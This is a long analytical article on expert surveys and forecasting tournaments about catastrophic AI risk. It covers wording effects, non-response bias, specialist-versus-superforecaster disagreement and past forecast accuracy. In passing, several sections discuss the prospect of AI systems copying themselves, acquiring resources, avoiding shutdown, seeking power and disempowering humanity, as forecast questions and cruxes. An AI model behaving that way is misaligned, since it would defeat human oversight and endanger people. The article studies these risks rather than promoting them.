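Questions about policy can produce similar confusion. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 35% of respondents chose slower global progress as the pace that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress and 27% the current speed. Researchers may well have changed their minds in three years of rapid progress. But asking which pace would make someone most optimistic is not quite the same as asking which policy they favour, and the comparison is fair only if both surveys drew on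 similar researchers.

### Giving 5% and worrying about something else

Suppose that 1,000 researchers all put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% and also think AI is already flooding the internet with false information. In a survey about the probability of extinction, their median answer will be 5%. In a survey about their biggest worry, all 1,000 may name false information, and the two surveys would then give opposite impressions of what the same people believe.

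ESPAI respondents gave similar answers when Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations each got 73%. The UCL result that researchers mostly worry about nearer problems is therefore not very surprising, and it doesn't refute the 5%.

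Researchers also distinguish between a problem's importance and its urgency. Another question in the 2023 round summarized computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable AI would follow its instructions literally, even when people had meant something else. About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Leaving it for later might be reasonable for a researcher who expects very capable machines in thirty years, but not in five.

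Open-ended questions also measure what comes to mind. Someone who has rarely thought about extinction won't mention it unprompted, but will usually give a number when asked for one.

These explanations do not fully resolve the tension. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average, far more than anyone expects from deepfakes. A researcher who took the 5% literally and ranked dangers by expected deaths would put extinction first. Some researchers may not rank dangers by expected deaths, since people often care more about harms that are already happening. Others may have typed "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". If many did, the number is a poor input for a cost-benefit calculation. The two surveys can't show how many did, because they had different respondents. It would help to ask the same researchers both questions and have them explain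 any mismatch.

### How much the wording matters

The most striking effect of wording in ESPAI was on forecast dates. Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents when HLMI would be feasible and another about the "full automation of labour", which they defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation only by 2116. The two milestones sound nearly the same, since a machine that can do every task a surgeon does can do a surgeon's job.

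The 2016 and 2022 rounds also had gaps of more than sixty years, so this result is not a one-off. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The automation question came after others about particular jobs, including one asking for an occupation likely to be among the last automated, which may have reminded respondents how hard some jobs are to automate. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

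The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's combined forecast put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally to get 2047. That is a sensible compromise, but 2047 is partly a result of how many people got each version.

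The combined dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers to estimate that person's probability for every other year, then average the curves and find the year when the average reaches 50%. Both steps require judgment calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of a panel is certain that HLMI will arrive within 20 years and the other half is certain that it is more than 200 years away. The average reaches 50% in year 20 and stays there for 180 years. Adding one more sceptic would delay the 50% date by at least 180 years. Real answers are spread more evenly, but the date in a headline can still move a long way without much change in what researchers believe.

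A contributor to *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the results, rightly advised people not to quote the HLMI date (2047) or the full automation date (2116) alone. A writer can make AI sound close or distant by choosing between them, and attribute either date to "the largest survey of AI researchers".

The shift between survey rounds is more trustworthy than the date from either round. Grace and colleagues used nearly the same questions in 2022 and 2023, so a bias in the wording should affect both rounds in roughly the same way. Between those rounds, the HLMI date moved 13 years closer and the full automation date 48 years closer. The HLMI date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. In the year after ChatGPT came out, researchers clearly came to expect advanced AI sooner.

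Four wordings of the risk question gave medians of 5% or 10%, so the risk figures appear more stable than the dates, but all four wordings asked for a percentage. Ezra Karger and colleagues tried a different format on college graduates in the study behind the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise. They gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk as "1 in X". Estimates of the existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million.

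AI Impacts doubts that the lightning effect, in which people overstate the chance of rare events until they think about them further, applies to AI researchers. Someone who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to type a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are even harder to read as attempts to express a tiny chance. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher numbers, but under the lightning effect their numbers should have been lower. AI Impacts also knows of only one study that has found the effect.

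The first two arguments are good. The third is weaker, because worry may lead people to think a lot about AI. The lightning example could also have misled people in the other direction, by suggesting that the right answer was tiny. Someone could easily settle the matter by giving a random half of the next ESPAI sample the "1 in X" format. Until then, the agreement among the four wordings shows only that the median is stable when researchers answer in percentages.

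### Who replied

Grace and colleagues got no reply from 85% of the researchers they reached. That isn't unusual. AI Impacts cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A low response rate can bias the results, but only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, writing in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, asked a critic to say how large the bias might be, and suggested as an example that researchers concerned about risk might be three times as likely to reply as others. If p is the share of respondents who are concerned, and concerned researchers are k times as likely to reply, the true share is

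p / (p + k(1 − p))

About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. For p = 0.4, the formula gives:

| Concerned researchers are this many times as likely to reply | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 40% |
| 1.5 | 31% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 10 | 6% |

If concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others (k = 3), an overall response rate of 15% would mean that about a third of them replied, compared with 11% of the others. That difference would be surprising, because the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. For comparison, AI Impacts found that women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate. Even with a threefold bias, nearly one researcher in five would give a 10% chance to a disaster on that scale.

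The same bias would have a limited effect on the median. If researchers with answers above the reported median were three times as likely to reply as those below it, the true median would be the answer a third of the way up the list of replies, ranked from lowest to highest. For the general question about extinction, the middle half of the answers covers 19 percentage points, probably from about 1% to 20%, so the corrected median would be between 1% and 5%.

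Some researchers decline to participate on principle. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 round, objecting that many of the questions came from an existential-risk perspective. If most sceptics did the same, the survey would miss people who would have lowered the result. AI Impacts says a tiny informal poll suggested that something like 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. In 2024 it also invited people who declined the survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said one motive was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

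Twelve replies are far too few to establish a rate, but the effect of a 10% rate is easy to work out. If a tenth of the non-respondents were sceptics who would all have answered 0%, they would make up 8.5% of all the researchers contacted. Adding them would move the median down to the answer now at about the 45th percentile. According to AI Impacts, that answer is still 5%, because so many people gave exactly that number.

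AI Impacts also found that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey, so few people could have quit over the questions about extinction. AI safety specialists seem more likely than others to take part, but only 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation lowers the overall estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

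The most persuasive check is restricted to respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. They are unlikely to have filled in a long questionnaire because they were worried about extinction, yet their median was also 5%. The headline number therefore can't be attributed to a crowd of worried activists.

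But this defence shows that the 5% is a fair picture of opinion by pointing out that people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer, which makes the figure weaker evidence about the risk itself. If a thousand geologists who had never thought about earthquakes in Portugal put the risk of a large one at 5%, nobody would be impressed that the seismologists agreed with them, because they might all have picked a small round number that sounded responsible. The check also can't detect sceptics who thought hard about the subject, decided it was nonsense and ignored the invitation, though the calculation above suggests it would take a lot of them to move the median.

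ESPAI at least has a list of everyone it contacted, so outsiders can do these calculations. Many expert surveys have no such list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk and governance, recruited partly through referrals and a public self-nomination form. Of these, 163 responded to 826 traceable invitations, a response rate of 20%. No rate can be calculated for the other 109, because nobody knows how many people saw the form or heard about the study and ignored it. A group like this may still be well informed, but its average can't represent the views of a wider profession.

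A better test of ESPAI would be to pay a random group of researchers much more than $50. If many more of them responded and their median was still 5%, the non-response objection would be much weaker, while a median of 2% would support it. Grace suggests a version of this test, and a commenter on the 2023 results proposed inviting about 4,000 randomly chosen people and paying each $100.

### Objections to the questions

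Some critics think the survey should not have asked about extinction in this way. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, van Erven complains that the survey encourages "baseless speculation" without saying how AI would cause extinction, what it would be able to do or when. Van Erven also thinks such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems.

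The question was vague, but that probably didn't inflate the result, since the median doubled when Grace and colleagues specified loss of human control as the cause. The complaint about distraction concerns how people use the answers, and it would apply even if the survey had measured opinion perfectly. Grace replies that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. ESPAI also covered everyday harms at some length, and half of the respondents saw those questions before any mention of extinction.

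The first question in the table is conditional on HLMI being built, which some researchers doubt will ever happen, so its 5% is the chance of an extremely bad outcome if HLMI exists. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of going extremely badly if it does, puts the overall risk from HLMI at 2.5%. The three questions about extinction are not conditional on HLMI being built, so a respondent who thinks it is impossible could answer 0%.

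The strongest remaining objection is that the 5% covers more than extinction. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" because they wanted to include futures in which some people survive but humanity has lost everything that matters. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two, and that some evidence suggests literal extinction got the smaller part. Several respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. A headline such as "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" therefore overstates the result, perhaps by a lot. Preventing extinction might also require different laws from preventing permanent disempowerment.

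## How specialists and superforecasters differ on long-run risk

ESPAI respondents completed the survey alone in about 15 minutes. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds.

The specialists studied or worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Superforecasters are generalists who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election. If the two groups had converged after months of discussion, their answer would have deserved more weight than either group's first guess, because the specialists knew more about the dangers and the superforecasters had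 better forecasting records.

### How the XPT worked

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words in total.

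Every participant estimated the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered some of 45 shorter-range questions on subjects such as spending on AI. The organisers wanted to reward accuracy but could not wait until 2100 to pay people. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other specialists and superforecasters would say and scored better the closer they came. The XPT also awarded prizes for persuasive explanations.

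Reciprocal scoring assumes that the best way to predict the answers of many thoughtful people is to work out what the evidence supports. But a participant can also score well by knowing what the others believe. The participants who scored best gave lower estimates of every risk. This is only weak support for the lower estimates, because the superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts together for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the specialists.

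### What the two groups forecast

In the XPT, a catastrophe was an event that killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The figures for particular causes come from *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview with Ezra Karger, the economist who led the study.

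| Median probability by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about the same |

The AI rows show only the answers of the AI specialists, who numbered about 30. Their 3% is not directly comparable with ESPAI's 5%, because the ESPAI question included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline.

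The specialists' median probability was about twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe from any cause and six times theirs for extinction. The two groups agreed on natural causes, where both could use the geological record, but disagreed on events with no comparable record. Karger had wondered beforehand whether specialists were worse at handling very small probabilities, and the agreement on asteroids counts against that.

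The AI specialists and superforecasters had similar expectations about how capable AI would become. The specialists' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The specialists expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. The two groups disagreed much more about how such systems would affect the world. The specialists gave a 25% chance that global economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

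Participants who thought the risk was high expected people to keep deploying powerful systems before anyone knew how to make them safe. Those who thought it was low expected regulation or simple caution to prevent this. They also argued that killing everyone would be very hard because millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. This argument is stronger against extinction than against catastrophe, which may help explain why the gap between the groups was larger for extinction.

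Part of the disagreement was still about timing. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction assuming that AI able to replace human workers arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the specialists' from 2% to 6%, so the specialists' median was still six times as high. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered this survey.)

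Estimates also varied enormously within each group, which the medians don't show. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, but few of them would have defended that particular number.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

Neither group changed its forecasts much, although the organisers paid people to be persuasive. To move from 0.38% to 3%, the median superforecaster would have needed evidence about eight times as likely to appear if AI were going to cause extinction as if it weren't. Apparently nobody produced evidence that the other side considered that strong.

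Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed clues about the future methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

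The second finding is the better evidence because it shows a mistake that the organisers could check. The first has an innocent explanation. Someone may sincerely believe that AI will be fairly harmless until it becomes much more capable, and so give a frightening forecast for 2100 but an ordinary one for 2024. The lack of feedback also protects sceptics, whose long-run forecasts won't be tested for decades either.

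Participants had more practical explanations. One said that comment threads were a poor way to discuss such a complicated subject and wished there had been calls. Another waited more than a week for replies, found most people's notes hard to follow, and never got to know their dozen or so teammates, most of whom were anonymous. Some forecasts were careless. One participant reported seeing people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. The dropout rate was 51% among specialists and 19% among superforecasters.

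The specialists were not a random sample either. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people consider AI one of the greatest dangers, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Ties to that movement could therefore explain some of the gap. Forecasting also closed at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the forecasts are a poor guide to what either group thinks now.

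A good record on short-range questions might have given readers a reason to prefer one side. But on the questions that have come due, the two groups were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

### Odds instead of percentages

The same study included the "1 in X" test on college graduates. When 912 of them answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the specialists' 6%. People from the same sample then saw ten events with known odds, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and answered in odds. The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

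This is alarming for anyone who relies on such surveys, but it doesn't show that the lower numbers are the real ones. The specialists and superforecasters put extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000. An estimate of 1 in 15 million for all causes is 600 times lower, so the second format probably pushed people too far down. FRI had also changed both the form of the answer and the examples. To separate their effects, a researcher could give one group percentages with the rare examples and another group odds with only everyday examples. A commenter on the announcement suggested something similar.

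Katja Grace doubts that ESPAI respondents meant tiny numbers. She also argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that even if other researchers replicated the effect of the format among people with strong mathematical training, they would still have to show that the "1 in X" answers were more reliable. She is right about that, but if changing the format can move the same people's answers that far, there is no more reason to trust the percentages until someone tests which answers are more reliable.

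Nobody has run the test on specialists or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the specialists already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Someone replied that the effect could be much smaller and still matter. If the new format divided the AI specialists' 3% by 750 instead of 750,000, their estimate would fall to 1 in 25,000, the same as their estimate for natural causes.

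### Sceptics and worriers work together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again with fewer people and only one subject. It recruited 11 people who thought AI very dangerous and 11 who did not for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, recruited through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because FRI chose both groups for their disagreement, the gap between them does not show how divided experts are in general.

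They spent eight weeks reading and discussing, partly on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They all forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but powerlessly under AI would not count.

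The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions contributed little to even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The project largely rules out misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement, a possibility the XPT had left open. In follow-up surveys, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not.

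The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also readier to trust arguments with several logical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Like the two camps that Field found among AI experts, they disagreed about what kind of thing AI is, and no single fact was likely to settle this disagreement.

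### The thousand-year agreement

The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI extended the period to 1,000 years and counted a wider set of bad outcomes. These included AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in people's ratings of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. The median probability that at least one would happen was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

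Both groups also expected "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that is better than people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics doubted that being good at thinking would quickly give AI that much power, because they thought it would also need physical abilities and some tasks would still require people.

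The groups may disagree somewhat about the danger itself as well as its date. FRI changed the period and the list of outcomes at the same time, and the longer list includes futures much less severe than extinction. A sceptic could assign most of the 30% to a long decline in well-being. Still, the sceptics clearly do not think AI is safe, although people often assume that of anyone with a tiny estimate for 2100. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

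### How to look for a crux

A crux is a narrower question whose answer would change someone's mind about the main one. FRI looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so that people could learn from them before it was too late to act.

To test a possible crux, ask each person for the chance that the event will happen and for their estimate of the main risk in both cases. The numbers have to fit together:

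risk now = P(event) × risk if it happens + P(no event) × risk if it doesn't

In one of FRI's examples, a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and gives a possible event a 20% chance. They would lower their estimate of the risk to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. These answers are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. On average, this person expects their estimate to move by about 7.5 percentage points, so the question is well worth asking.

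A question can be informative for both people and still fail to bring them together. Suppose that two people put the main risk at 20% and 1%, and both give some event a 50% chance. The first would move to 30% if it happened and 10% if it didn't, the second to 1.5% or 0.5%. The gap between them would become 28.5 points or 9.5 points, which averages 19, exactly where it started. This is true in general. If two people agree on how likely the event is, they can't expect the result to bring them closer. A useful crux for settling an argument is one whose outcome they predict differently, as in this invented case:

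| | Chance of the event | Risk now | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 80% | 20% | 24% | 4% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap | | 19 points | 18.5 points | 3.5 points |

The gap narrows whatever happens, though by much more if the sceptic's prediction is right.

The strongest shared crux FRI found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the sceptics' estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. If not, the concerned group would worry less, since years of progress would have passed without the abilities they feared. FRI calculated that, for the typical pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

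That figure partly reflects the choice to measure the gap in percentage points. A sceptic who moves from 0.1% to 1% has raised their estimate tenfold but narrowed the gap by less than one point. The sceptics also gave this event only about a 1% chance, so they did not expect to learn much from waiting to see whether it happened.

Most of the other good cruxes worked for only one side. For the concerned group, these were mainly about progress in making AI follow human intentions, though one was whether major powers would go to war, perhaps because a war could start a race to build better AI. For the sceptics, they were mainly about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Several common topics of public debate, including AI's near-term effects on the economy, were poor cruxes. Someone who wants to persuade a sceptic should therefore start by asking what would change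 the sceptic's mind, which may be quite different from what persuaded someone who is already concerned.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. FRI thinks the most likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of view as a sign of important new evidence. That is sensible, but it means a few influential people could move many apparently separate estimates together.

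### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI launched in June 2025, tracks opinion over time, whereas the XPT captured it at one moment. FRI is putting new questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public roughly every month for three years. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. They explain their forecasts, and many questions resolve soon enough for FRI to score the answers.

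In the panel's first three waves, superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers to 69% of the questions about AI progress. Where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave, on major risks, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panel members answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

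| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid-progress scenario, the median forecast for a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because it left less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed hundreds of millions of people.

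FRI also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore don't give low probabilities to every frightening outcome. Accidents and cyberattacks on this scale have many precedents, whereas in the XPT, superforecasters differed most from specialists on the outcomes least like anything that has happened before.

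Journalists could easily report the 62% as "most experts expect an AI disaster". That would mislead readers who didn't know that the bar was 50 deaths. Meeting the 10% threshold would take about 16 million times as many.

### When a vote share looked like a probability

The 2% and 10% are both conditional, so neither is the experts' overall forecast. To combine them, a reader would need to know how likely the experts think each scenario is and what they would forecast for anything in between. FRI's first LEAP report, in late 2025, seemed to supply the scenario probabilities. The average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

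FRI had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. As readers soon noticed, the 23% was therefore a predicted share of a vote, not the probability of the scenario. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote is not giving the candidate a 55% chance of victory, and may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

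An expert's probability for a scenario can be far from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Suppose one expert gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance and expects the whole panel to choose whichever scenario comes true. This expert should predict an average share of 23%. A second expert gives the rapid scenario only a 5% chance, but expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it comes true and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. This expert's average is also 23% (0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20). Nobody can work out the experts' probabilities from their predicted shares without knowing how divided each expert expected the panel to be.

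FRI asked about a vote because "rapid progress" covers a long list of achievements, and there had to be some way to decide in 2030 which scenario had come closest. But a scenario can win the vote as the closest match without coming true in every detail, so even a real probability of winning would not be the probability of the scenario as written.

FRI corrected the wording after readers pointed out the problem. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Using the original figures to weight the Wave 9 forecasts would give an answer that looks precise but has no basis. The medians do support a rough range of 2% to 10% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, provided that the experts' estimate for moderate progress lies between the other two.

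## How well past expert forecasts of AI did

Over about twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which Grace and colleagues cite in their paper on the AI survey. On average, the experts did barely better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. They were hardly more accurate within their own speciality than well-read outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one. These results are a good reason to check AI researchers' record before trusting their forecasts, but they don't show that AI researchers are bad at forecasting AI, because Tetlock didn't study AI researchers.

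### The first 38 results from the XPT

The XPT, a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated catastrophic risks, included 172 questions, 38 of which had come due by mid-2025. Those 38 covered subjects such as AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

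Individual participants still failed to beat two simple methods, forecasting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change method, but it didn't beat the trend. Tetlock's experts had lost to the same kind of rule. For a near-term question with good past data, it therefore makes sense to start from the trend and ask an expert for reasons to depart from it.

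Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. The specialists expected faster progress in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may partly explain why the two groups tied overall.

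### A worked example with four AI results

The specialists did better on the questions about AI alone. Language models scored higher than either group expected on three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems): MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each outcome.

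| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio measures how strongly one result favours the specialists. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that either group is equally likely to have the right probabilities for AI progress. After the MATH result, the reader should favour the specialists by 2.3 to 1. If the four results were independent, the reader could multiply the ratios:

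2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Odds of 65 to 1, which would be nearly conclusive, greatly overstate the evidence because the four results weren't independent. The same improvements in language models probably contributed to all of them. If the results amount to a single surprise, they should count as one result with a typical ratio of about 2.8 (the fourth root of 65). The right figure is between 2.8 and 65, and probably much closer to 2.8.

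The choice of questions also favours the specialists. These four stand out from the 38 because AI did surprisingly well on them, so any group that expects fast progress will look good on them. Choosing the questions on hydrogen and carbon capture instead could make the superforecasters look better. Over all 38 questions, neither group had a clear advantage.

The specialists were also wrong, though less so than the superforecasters. If we treat the four as yes-or-no questions, the specialists' average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

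An earlier test makes the difference less likely to be a fluke. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which people forecast benchmark scores. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. However, the two tests overlap, since both included the MATH benchmark.

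### The milestones in the researcher surveys

Researchers who answered ESPAI, the survey behind the 5% figure, also gave dates for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared these dates with what had happened by 2023. The 2016 group looked impressive, dating six milestones too early and six too late, and getting the year exactly right for AI writing good school essays, which was 2023.

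The 2022 group did far worse. Nine milestones came earlier than their median dates and none came later. The group had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened by the time of the survey. For example, a program had beaten poker champions in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, and respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years.

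Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a delay that sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever the year. If everyone always says "in about six years", forecasts made six years before the event will look much better than those made a few months before. The evidence partly supports this. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, whereas a fixed delay would have moved it six. The 2016 group's success is therefore weaker evidence of their skill than it seemed in 2023.

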